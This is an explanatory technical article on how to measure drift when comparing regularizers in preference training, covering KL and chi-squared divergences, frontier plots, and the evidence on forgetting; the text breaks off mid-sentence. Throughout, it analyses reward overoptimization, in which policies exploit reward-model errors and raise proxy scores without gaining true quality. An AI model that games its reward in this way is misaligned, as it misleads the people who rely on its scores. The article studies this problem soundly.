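# Choosing the drift measure for matched-budget comparisons of preference regularizers

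## What a matched-budget comparison is and the quantities it needs

Preference training adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. Most methods include a regularizer, a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. Researchers now have several such penalties. A matched-budget comparison ranks them by the quality each one reaches at the same amount of movement, called the budget.

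Suppose someone trains models with regularizers A and B, each at five strengths, and has to say which regularizer is better. The ten resulting models differ both in quality and in how far training moved them from the starting model. A ranking that ignores this distance may reflect the chosen strengths more than the regularizers.

The default penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which most implementations use as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). Researchers have proposed alternatives to address specific problems with it. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) links the default to a loss of variety in the responses. On a dialogue dataset, the default gave the highest alignment accuracy of the penalties tested (67.2 percent, against 54.3 for the lowest) but the least varied text. *Correcting the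 Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. Theory has not settled which penalty is best. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a whole family of penalties the cumulative shortfall from the optimum grows only logarithmically with the number of training rounds. However, it measures each shortfall against the optimum of that penalty's own objective, so the bounds for two penalties are not on the same scale.

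### The objective and its divergences

A language model in this setting is a policy, written π: given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, from which drift is measured. Usually it is a model that developers have already fine-tuned to follow instructions, though Lambert notes that it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. A reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of responses, gives each response a score r(x, y). This score is the proxy reward. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

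E_π[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref),

the expected proxy reward minus β times a divergence, averaged over prompts. The coefficient β sets the price of drift.

Four choices of D recur in the literature, and all four fit one formula, the f-divergence:

D_f(π, π_ref) = E_{y∼π_ref}[ f( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 that is strictly convex at 1, so D_f is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference policy and 0.6 and 0.4 under the trained policy.

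| Divergence | Formula | f(u), with u = π/π_ref | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref) | Σ π log(π/π_ref) | u log u | 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311 nats |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) | Σ π_ref log(π_ref/π) | −log u | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 nats |
| Chi-squared | Σ π²/π_ref − 1 | (u − 1)² | 0.36/0.9 + 0.16/0.1 − 1 = 1.000 |
| Total variation | ½ Σ abs(π − π_ref) | ½ abs(u − 1) | ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.300 |

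A nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms. The spread in the last column comes mostly from the rare response, which training has made four times as likely. Chi-squared uses that ratio of 4 directly, and the rare response contributes 1.6 to a sum of 2.0, from which the formula subtracts 1. Reverse KL uses only the logarithm of the ratio, which is 1.39. Forward KL also uses the logarithm but weights each response by its probability under the reference policy, so the rare response counts for little. Total variation adds up the probability that has moved, without using ratios.

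Some papers halve the chi-squared divergence, which would turn the 1.000 into 0.500. Huang and colleagues also use a coverage coefficient, the average of π/π_ref under the trained policy. It equals the unhalved chi-squared divergence plus 1, which is 2.0 in the example.

### Why equal β and final reward both mislead

The two-response example shows what goes wrong when every regularizer is run at the same β, which would be the simplest procedure. The common response earns a reward of 0, the rare one earns 1, and β is 0.5. The policy that maximizes the objective gives the rare response a probability of 0.45 with reverse KL, 0.59 with forward KL, 0.19 with chi-squared, and 1.00 with total variation. The average reward equals that probability, so total variation ranks first by a wide margin and chi-squared ranks last.

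The ranking arises only because four different quantities were multiplied by the same 0.5. With two responses, a single number describes a policy, and each of the four regularizers only changes where that number falls between 0.1 and 1. At equal drift on any of the four measures, their rewards are therefore identical.

Language models show the same mismatch. Wang and colleagues report that forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence take considerably larger values than reverse KL. When they subtracted these penalties from the reward in PPO (proximal policy optimization, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this task), training became unstable.

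Even methods derived from the same reverse-KL objective do not share a scale for β. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models with six loss functions and judged the results with a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model. The squared loss and a truncated version of it did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10, but their best scores were similar and occurred at a similar reverse KL. Someone comparing all six at β = 1 would have found differences that disappear when β is tuned for each loss.

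In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a factor for converting β between losses that was fitted to one set-up would have failed in the next. They derive a factor that holds near the reference policy, which implies that the logistic loss at a given β regularizes about as strongly as the squared loss at half that β, but the optima they measured differed by roughly a factor of ten. In a second evaluation, with a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge, every variant did best at a β between about 0.1 and 1.

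Comparing final rewards, with no attention to β or to drift, runs into a different problem. If the reward in question is the proxy reward, the advantage goes to whoever penalized drift least, because a cheaper penalty leaves training freer to raise the score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns of this case: a policy's reward (*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024)

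 can rest on a very large divergence from the reference policy.

Comparing runs by their final reward is unreliable even with a better reward. The gold reward is the score that an experiment treats as the truth, usually from a larger reward model that the policy is not trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to observe how the gold reward diverges from the proxy reward used in training. Overoptimization occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. Huang and colleagues attribute it to limited coverage, because the policy drifts towards responses unlike those that people compared, and the reward model is inaccurate there. A run's final gold reward therefore depends on whether training stopped before the peak, at it or well past it, so a good regularizer that ran for too long can score lower than a poor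 one that was stopped in time.

### Reading a frontier plot

The usual remedy is to plot reward against drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the reason in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and later papers repeat it: slightly higher reward at much higher KL is not necessarily an improvement. In their experiment, models continued film reviews with positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They made 22 training runs, varying the parameter that limits each method's drift. They used target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO, and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for their own method. After every 100 training steps, they evaluated the policy on test prompts and recorded its average true reward and its average reverse KL, summed over the tokens of each response.

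Each point on such a plot is one policy at one moment of training. The frontier is the curve of the best reward a method reaches at each level of drift. Researchers trace it by varying β, training time, or both. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, a 2025 comparison of a new algorithm with PPO, uses only the policies at the end of training, so each run gives one point. Tang and colleagues pooled checkpoints from many values of β, and for the logistic loss the segments from neighbouring values formed a nearly continuous curve.

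The path of a single run is not necessarily a frontier. In the plot from the dense-reward experiments, ordinary PPO training overshot to a high KL and then came back, tracing a hook. Such a run can pass through the same drift twice with different rewards, and only the point with the higher reward belongs on the frontier.

When a paper reports that method A is "higher at the same drift", it means that among policies the chosen measure places equally far from the reference policy, A's best one gets a higher reward. On a plot of reward against drift, this is a vertical gap between the two methods' curves. The horizontal gap shows how much less drift A needs to reach a given reward, which is why *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) marks the top left corner as the ideal. Rafailov and colleagues made the stronger claim that their method's curve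 lay above PPO's at every KL. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* reports curves so close together that it attributes most of the differences to noise. Neither result necessarily holds under another drift measure, because two policies with equal reverse KL can differ in chi-squared divergence.

The choice of quality measure for the vertical axis also matters. Proxy reward may keep rising across the whole plotted range of drift, while gold reward, or the win rate from an independent judge, often peaks and then falls. This fall is overoptimization, where further drift makes the responses worse. Two methods may follow the same curve and differ only in how far along it they are. Their curves may also peak at different heights, which is a better reason to prefer one of them.

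### Methods without a separate reward model

Some of the methods in these comparisons never compute a proxy reward or a divergence while they train. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the reverse-KL objective. The policy that maximizes that objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the usual model of human choice, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference of their rewards, so the prompt term cancels, and training can minimize

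−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

over a fixed dataset, where y_w is the response people preferred, y_l the one they rejected, and σ the logistic function. Wang and colleagues extend the recipe to other divergences by putting the derivative f′ of the chosen divergence in place of the logarithm.

The loss is computed only on responses already in the dataset, whereas reverse KL is an average over responses sampled from the trained policy. Tang and colleagues show that near the reference policy such losses penalize a squared difference of log-ratios on the dataset's pairs. In their summarization runs, this quantity tracked reverse KL fairly well when β was large and poorly when β was small. The experimenter therefore has to measure drift after training, by sampling responses from each policy and using them to estimate reverse KL.

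Direct alignment methods can overoptimize even though they have no reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, and found that win rates rose and then fell as reverse KL grew. Loosely regularized runs often did best after a quarter of an epoch. IPO ended at lower KL than the other two for the same β, so β alone would again have been a poor basis for matching.

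The choice of horizontal axis remains open, and there are three candidates. The first is reverse KL, used for every method regardless of which divergence it penalized in training. The second is the divergence that each method penalized, so the measure differs between methods. The third is a direct comparison of responses, which measures how far the trained policy's text has moved from the reference policy's.

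## Deciding what the drift budget should stand for

Choosing a horizontal axis is easier once the experimenter has said what the budget is for. Drift can mean how strongly training has optimized against the reward model, or how much of the policy's score comes from the reward model's mistakes. It can also mean how much of the reference policy's ability was lost in training, or how different the responses look to a user. A policy can drift far in one of these senses and hardly at all in another.

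Each meaning of the drift budget has an observable outcome, so we can test a candidate measure by grouping policies from several methods by their value on it and checking whether the outcome agrees across methods. If methods at the same value have lost the same amount of earlier ability, the measure is a fair budget for loss of ability. If the relationship between the measure and that loss differs by method, matching on the measure favors one of them. The outcome cannot be the gold reward itself, because if all methods at the same value earned the same gold reward, every comparison would be a tie.

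| What the budget stands for | What should agree between methods at equal drift | Measure this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization pressure on the reward model | How close each method is to the peak of its gold reward | Proxy reward |
| Exposure to reward-model error | How much of the proxy gain is error | A measure that reacts strongly to large values of π/π_ref, such as chi-squared |
| Loss of earlier abilities | The drop on tasks unrelated to the training | KL on the training prompts, or the drop itself |
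| Change that users notice | How different readers find the responses | A distance between responses |

### Optimization pressure

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. On these labels they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy in two ways: PPO without a KL penalty, and best-of-n, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n also defines a policy, and its reverse KL can be calculated from n. It is about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000.

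With d standing for the square root of reverse KL, the gain in gold reward over the reference policy fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. Both curves rise and then fall, with the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for PPO. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to 60,000, so the good fit at larger n was a real prediction. The PPO form has an infinite slope at zero drift, and they doubt that it holds close to the reference policy.

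Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, so KL passed the test within one method. It failed between methods because PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to gain gold reward and to start losing it again. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, while each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced. KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, and roughly with the square of the number of steps in PPO without a penalty. They mostly used default PPO settings, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other set-ups.

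If staying close to the reference policy in KL is valuable in itself, this result favors best-of-n, which gets more quality per nat. But KL does not work as a measure of how far a method has exploited the proxy. If it did, both methods should start to overoptimize at about the same KL, and best-of-n started at a much lower KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms.

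They support the conclusion with two counterexamples. In one, a policy changes in ways unrelated to reward. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the reference policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes it always say "Sure". Reverse KL rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while proxy and gold reward don't change. Ten independent changes of this kind would add 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 sampling does.

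The other counterexample is a small change concentrated on one behavior. Suppose the reference policy invents a citation in 1 of every 1,000 answers and the trained policy does so in 20, with probabilities otherwise scaled in proportion. Invented citations become twenty times as common, but reverse KL rises by only 0.041 nats.

As an alternative axis, Gao and colleagues propose the proxy reward, which is the quantity that both methods maximize. Plotted against it, PPO and best-of-n look much more alike, though the curves do not coincide. At first PPO needs a larger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, and later it peaks at a higher gold reward. (The height of a peak is the same on every axis, since a new axis moves the policies sideways and leaves their gold rewards alone.)

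Proxy reward works as an axis only if all methods optimize against the same reward model, as PPO and best-of-n did here. DPO trains against no reward model, and the reward implied by its loss is specific to each policy. An experimenter could fit a reward model to the same preference data and score every policy with it, but a DPO policy's score would measure only how well its responses suit a model it never trained against, not optimization pressure. Scores from different reward models also have no common zero or scale, so Gao and colleagues had to recenter and recalibrate theirs before comparing them.

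In the same experiments, PPO with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, with no measurable change in gold reward. Penalized and unpenalized training therefore show no measurable difference in gold reward when matched on KL, but they do differ when matched on proxy reward.

### The case for KL: a ceiling on the gain

Most comparisons of regularizers are about exposure to reward-model error, because the penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from those errors. There is a theoretical argument for using KL in these comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that a policy with a KL budget of K can raise the expected gold reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses. The paper's model assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed and that the reference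 policy chooses responses independently of their rewards.

The proof takes a few lines. For any function g of the response, a standard inequality relates its average under the two policies:

E_π[g] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(g)].

Take g = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward and t any positive number. Under the reference policy R is normal, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Writing Δ for the gain E_π[R] − μ and dividing by t gives

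Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A budget of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2σ, and a budget of 8 nats allows at most 4σ. This explains why gold reward at first grows with the square root of KL in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The amount of preference data sets another ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If only a fraction p of all responses are possible answers to a given prompt, the data cover about 2pM of them at most. About all the others the policy has learned nothing, so it can expect no gain from choosing them. The best it can do is pick the top response among those covered, and the expected maximum of N normal draws lies at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Together the two ceilings give

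Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that reach this bound up to a constant factor. They recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. Under that rule, ten times as many comparisons raise the budget by only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

Their experiments tested the dependence on M using a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold labels and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each dataset size from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variance, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A curve in log M did nearly as well, at 99.0 percent. When they added realistic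 noise, which flipped about a third of the labels, the fits for the two smaller proxies fell to between 94.7 and 96.3 percent, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy.

The data clearly favor logarithmic growth over faster growth but only weakly favor the exact form that the theory predicts. Aouad and colleagues used two optimization methods, best-of-n and reweighting a fixed pool of sampled responses. Neither involves training a policy, so the results don't show how close PPO or DPO comes to the ceiling.

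### Why equal KL does not mean equal exposure

A ceiling limits what a method can gain, but two methods can fall short of it by very different amounts, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the reference policy's responses vary independently in their gold reward, the proxy's error, and a feature of style that affects neither. Each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy reward is gold reward plus error. Shifting the three averages by g, e and s then gives a reverse KL of (g² + e² + s²)/2 nats. The policies below all have a reverse KL of exactly 2 nats.

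| What the policy does with its 2 nats | Gold gain | Gain from error | Proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves true quality only | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Maximizes the proxy reward | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Exploits the error only | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Changes the style only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

KL fixes how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. The same inequality that bounds the gold gain also bounds the gain from error, at 2.00 in this example. Two methods at equal KL therefore have the same worst case, but how much they actually gain from error can still differ.

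Proxy reward also cannot separate the cases, because the policy that improves true quality and the one that exploits the error have the same proxy gain. In an experiment with a gold reward model, the experimenter can measure exposure directly as proxy gain minus gold gain, provided the two scores are on a common scale. Gao and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of how far a policy has exploited the proxy.

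### When the tail of the error is heavy

The shared worst case rests on an assumption about how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens without it. The paper models the proxy reward as true utility, which corresponds to the gold reward, plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small reverse KL.

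The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. These responses score at least t each, so they raise the average by roughly c or more. The KL cost is approximately

(c/t) · log[(c/t)/F̄(t)],

where F̄(t) is the reference policy's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost tends to zero as the threshold rises. The table works this out for a gain of at least 10. In the heavy-tailed case F̄(t) is t⁻³, and in the light-tailed case it is e⁻ᵗ.

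| Threshold t | Probability above t after training | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 percent | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 percent | 0.0024 | 10,000,000 | 10.0 |

Now suppose the heavy tail comes from the error, and gold reward has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues show that as KL approaches zero, the average of a light-tailed quantity returns to its value under the reference policy. The policy then has an enormous proxy reward but no gain in gold reward. It appears at the far left of a KL plot, where a reader would mistake it for a cautious policy.

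Chi-squared divergence reacts in the opposite way, as the table shows, because it uses the ratio π/π_ref directly. It also bounds the gain from error, even when the error has heavy tails, as long as the error has finite variance under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that gain is at most the chi-squared divergence times that variance. This bound is the best reason to use chi-squared, or the closely related coverage coefficient, when the budget stands for exposure. The bound is again only an upper limit, and a harmless stylistic change that makes a rare phrase common would also produce a large chi-squared value.

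Kwa and colleagues also examined whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random token sequences, and the larger one also on text from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal on the chat model's text. On random tokens they looked normal for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger one. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scores highly. If a policy used the best of these in 1 percent of its responses, its KL would be 13.35 nats and its reward would rise by only about 0.026, which is far from the catastrophic case. They could not search the whole space of sequences, so this result does not rule out the catastrophic case, though a bounded reward function would.

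Light tails do not make KL safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of gold reward, and gold reward is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's gold reward without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed overoptimization. The most likely explanation, according to Kwa and colleagues, is that error and gold reward are not independent, because the features that inflate the reward also make responses worse. The gold reward lost per nat of drift then depends on which features a method amplifies, and neither KL nor the shape of the tail measures that.

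### Loss of earlier abilities

KL has its best empirical support as a measure of forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate fixed example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured how much its performance dropped on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with SFT had forgotten much more.

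To find out which measure of drift accounts for this, they used a small network that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognize items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and recorded how much accuracy it lost on the clothes. For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to the results and reported R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

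| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, three variants | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two variants | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues measured every distance between outputs on inputs from the new task, so an experimenter needs no data from the abilities at risk. Forward KL also passes the test that equal values should go with equal outcomes, because reinforcement learning and SFT fell on a single curve of forgetting against forward KL. SFT with two different sets of correct labels fell on that curve too, even though the two sets led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the labels that solve the task with the smallest possible KL, models trained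 on them with SFT forgot less than models trained with reinforcement learning.

In the language-model runs, R² fell to 0.71, which the paper attributes to noise in estimating both KL and accuracy. The ranking of the measures comes from the digit task alone, where the gap between forward and reverse KL is small. Results from a classifier with ten possible outputs are also weak evidence about which direction of KL to prefer for whole responses.

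Later work found a looser connection between forward KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and training tasks. Reinforcement learning had the smallest KL and the least forgetting, but among SFT variants a larger KL sometimes came with less forgetting. For example, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own correct answers to exam questions reached a KL of 39.3 and lost 34.6 percent on other tasks. When trained on a larger model's answers instead, it reached a KL of 48.4 but lost 28.9 percent.

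The values did not carry over between training tasks either. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle gave the same model a KL of 70.6 and no loss, while SFT on instruction-following gave it a KL of 61.1 and a loss of 26.2 percent. A KL budget for forgetting therefore makes sense only within one training task.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives more support to KL. It follows models through further fine-tuning after preference training and finds that their rewards for safety and helpfulness both fall as the KL per token from the preference-trained model grows. Across models of different kinds and sizes, this KL stayed below 0.3 per token in most training settings. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) starts from the view that the KL between outputs does not fully predict forgetting, and examines how much of a model's internal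 circuitry survives training. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits than SFT did, but learned the task more slowly.

Almost all of this evidence comes from comparing reinforcement learning with SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, their KL values usually differed by a factor of ten or more. Two regularizers in otherwise identical preference training will typically differ far less, and a correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence about small differences. The regularizer may also matter less for forgetting than where the training responses come from. *Retaining by Doing* ran the same reinforcement-learning algorithm with and without a KL penalty and found similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting in every combination of model and task except Llama models trained on instruction-following.

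An experimenter who cares about forgetting can hold forgetting itself equal across methods, instead of a predictor of it. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) does this when comparing methods for teaching a model new facts. For each method, it varies the learning rate and keeps the version that learned the most while losing no more than about 5 points on each of three benchmarks, which cover instruction-following, mathematics and coding.

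The same paper shows why a model's capabilities still need to be checked when training includes a KL penalty. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic news, the penalty kept the mathematics score at 36.2, compared with 37.2 before training and 23.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. After training on biomedical documents, the penalized model scored 28.2, slightly below the 29.7 from ordinary fine-tuning.

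Matching on benchmark losses makes the result depend on the benchmarks chosen, and an ability that none of them covers can disappear unnoticed. But it works for every regularizer, including those that never compute a divergence.

### Change that users notice

Probability-based measures are least suited to a budget for visible change. Reverse KL is 0.69 nats for replacing "Certainly" with "Sure" but 0.041 nats for inventing citations twenty times as often, though most users would consider the second change larger. Total variation has the same problem, at 0.5 for the wording change and 0.019 for the citations.

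A measure for this purpose has to compare the responses themselves and count two wordings of the same answer as close. Testing it requires human readers, who compare responses from the reference policy with responses from trained policies at the same measured distance and judge how much has changed. If they find one method's responses more altered than another's, the measure fails to capture a change they can see. Averages can also hide what individual users experience, because a policy that changes 1 percent of its answers beyond recognition may have the same average distance as one that slightly rephrases all of them.

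## Reverse KL as the common axis, and whom it favors

Published comparisons usually put reverse KL on the horizontal axis, whichever divergence the methods penalized in training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of preference training, says that researchers commonly compare variants of an algorithm at a fixed KL from the initial model.

Reverse KL is the common axis largely because it is convenient to estimate. Experimenters already have to generate responses from the trained policy to measure their reward. Subtracting each response's log-probability under the reference policy from its log-probability under the trained policy gives a log-ratio, and the mean of these log-ratios estimates reverse KL. This works for any policy that assigns probabilities to responses, including one trained with DPO. Best-of-n can be placed on the axis without sampling, because Gao and colleagues calculate its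 reverse KL as log n − (n − 1)/n.

Reverse KL also gives different methods a common unit, which β did not do for the loss functions that Tang and colleagues compared. Developers can also aim for a chosen KL, and they often adjust β during training to hold it near a target, according to Kwa and colleagues. Many already track KL because, as Lambert explains, a very large value can be a sign of a bug or a broken model.

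Using reverse KL as the common axis favors methods that penalize reverse KL, because they are trained to get as much reward as possible per nat of reverse KL, while a method that penalizes chi-squared divergence is trained to trade reward against that instead. This advantage holds for proxy reward. Whether it holds for gold reward depends on where the reward model makes its mistakes.

### The advantage on proxy reward

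Let π* be the policy that maximizes E_π[r] − β·D(π), where r is the proxy reward and D is any divergence from the reference policy. Take any other policy π that has drifted no further, so that D(π) ≤ D(π*). Then:

1. E_π*[r] − β·D(π*) ≥ E_π[r] − β·D(π), because π* is the optimum.
2. E_π*[r] − E_π[r] ≥ β·(D(π*) − D(π)), after rearranging.
3. The right-hand side is at least zero, so π* has at least as much proxy reward as π.

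Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove this for reverse KL and describe it as a standard result. They also prove the converse: the policy with the highest proxy reward within a given KL budget also maximizes the penalized objective for some β. Exact optima of the KL-penalized objective therefore trace the highest possible frontier of proxy reward against reverse KL. But the three lines don't depend on D being reverse KL, so a chi-squared penalty has the same guarantee on a chi-squared axis.

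A small example shows the ranking change with the axis. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 under the reference policy and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With a reverse-KL penalty and β of about 0.62, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·5^r. With a chi-squared penalty, it is π_ref·(1 + b(r − 0.11)), where 0.11 is the reference policy's average reward and b = 1/(2β). (The formula holds up to b of about 9.1, where the probability of A reaches zero.)

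| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy reward | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 |
| KL-regularized | 0.563, 0.281, 0.156 | 0.594 | 0.486 | 2.67 |
| Chi-squared-regularized, b = 3.87 | 0.517, 0.400, 0.083 | 0.566 | 0.486 | 1.76 |
| Chi-squared-regularized, b = 4.76 | 0.429, 0.471, 0.100 | 0.671 | 0.693 | 2.67 |

The KL-regularized policy has a higher proxy reward than the other policy at equal reverse KL (0.594 to 0.566) but a lower one at equal chi-squared (0.594 to 0.671). Each policy is the exact optimum of its own objective, and both objectives use the same rewards. A lead in proxy reward on the reverse-KL axis is therefore almost no evidence that reverse KL is the better penalty.

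At equal reverse KL, the KL-regularized policy makes C 15.6 times as likely as before and B 3.1 times, compared with 8.3 and 4.4 times for the chi-squared-regularized policy. Chi-squared penalizes large increases in a rare response's probability much more than reverse KL does, so the KL-regularized policy puts more probability on the response that the reward model scores highest.

### Why the advantage need not carry over to gold reward

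The guarantee carries over to gold reward if gold reward rises linearly with proxy reward, because the policy with the highest proxy reward then also has the highest gold reward. Otherwise it can fail. The table gives the same policies' gold reward under four assumptions about the responses' true value.

| Gold value of A, B, C | KL-regularized | Chi-squared-regularized, equal reverse KL | Chi-squared-regularized, equal chi-squared |
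|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (same as the proxy) | 0.594 | 0.566 | 0.671 |
| 0, 1, 1.5 (C overrated) | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.621 |
| 0, 1, 0 (C exploits the reward model) | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.471 |
| 0, 0, 2 (the error is on B) | 0.313 | 0.166 | 0.200 |

When C is a worthless response that exploits the reward model, the chi-squared-regularized policy scores 0.400 and the KL-regularized policy scores 0.281 at equal reverse KL, the comparison that supposedly favors the KL-regularized policy. The KL-regularized policy has put 0.156 of its probability on C, which adds nothing to its score. If B keeps its gold value of 1, the KL-regularized policy scores higher at equal reverse KL only if C is worth more than about 1.62. The row with C at 1.5 shows that it can score lower even when the reward model ranks all three responses correctly.

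An error on B has the opposite effect. The chi-squared-regularized policy spreads its probability more widely and puts more of it on B, so it does worse, by 0.313 to 0.166. It also does worse when the policies are matched on chi-squared divergence, by 0.313 to 0.200.

When A's gold value is zero, the result depends only on the ratio of C's gold value to B's. The chi-squared-regularized policy wins on both axes if the ratio is below 1.62, and the KL-regularized policy wins on both if it is above 3.38. The choice of axis decides the winner only between those values. The proxy's ratio is 2, which falls in that range, so the ranking by proxy reward changed with the axis.

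Exact optimization does not prevent the KL-regularized policy from overoptimizing either. For a policy over a finite set of responses, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives in closed form how KL and true reward change as the penalty weakens, and finds overoptimization when the reward model was trained on limited data. In the example with a worthless C, the KL-regularized policy's gold reward peaks at 0.322, at a reverse KL of 1.27 nats, and then falls towards zero. The chi-squared-regularized policy's gold reward peaks at 0.818, at 2.33 nats.

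Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can be far larger. Their reference policy splits nearly all its probability equally between two responses, so a budget of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, lets a policy move almost all of it to either one. Most users get a little value from one of these responses, while a tiny minority values the other highly. Nearly all comparisons in the data are against a third response that most users prefer to both. A single reward model fitted to these comparisons gives the minority's favorite the higher score, so the KL-constrained optimum puts almost all its probability on that response. The best policy within the same budget gives users a higher average value, by a factor that grows exponentially with how closely users' choices follow their preferences.

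### Which kind of error is typical

For noise that has nothing to do with quality, the reverse-KL method keeps its advantage. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the proxy reward is gold reward plus an independent error and both are normally distributed. The expected gold reward of a response then rises in a straight line with its proxy reward, with slope

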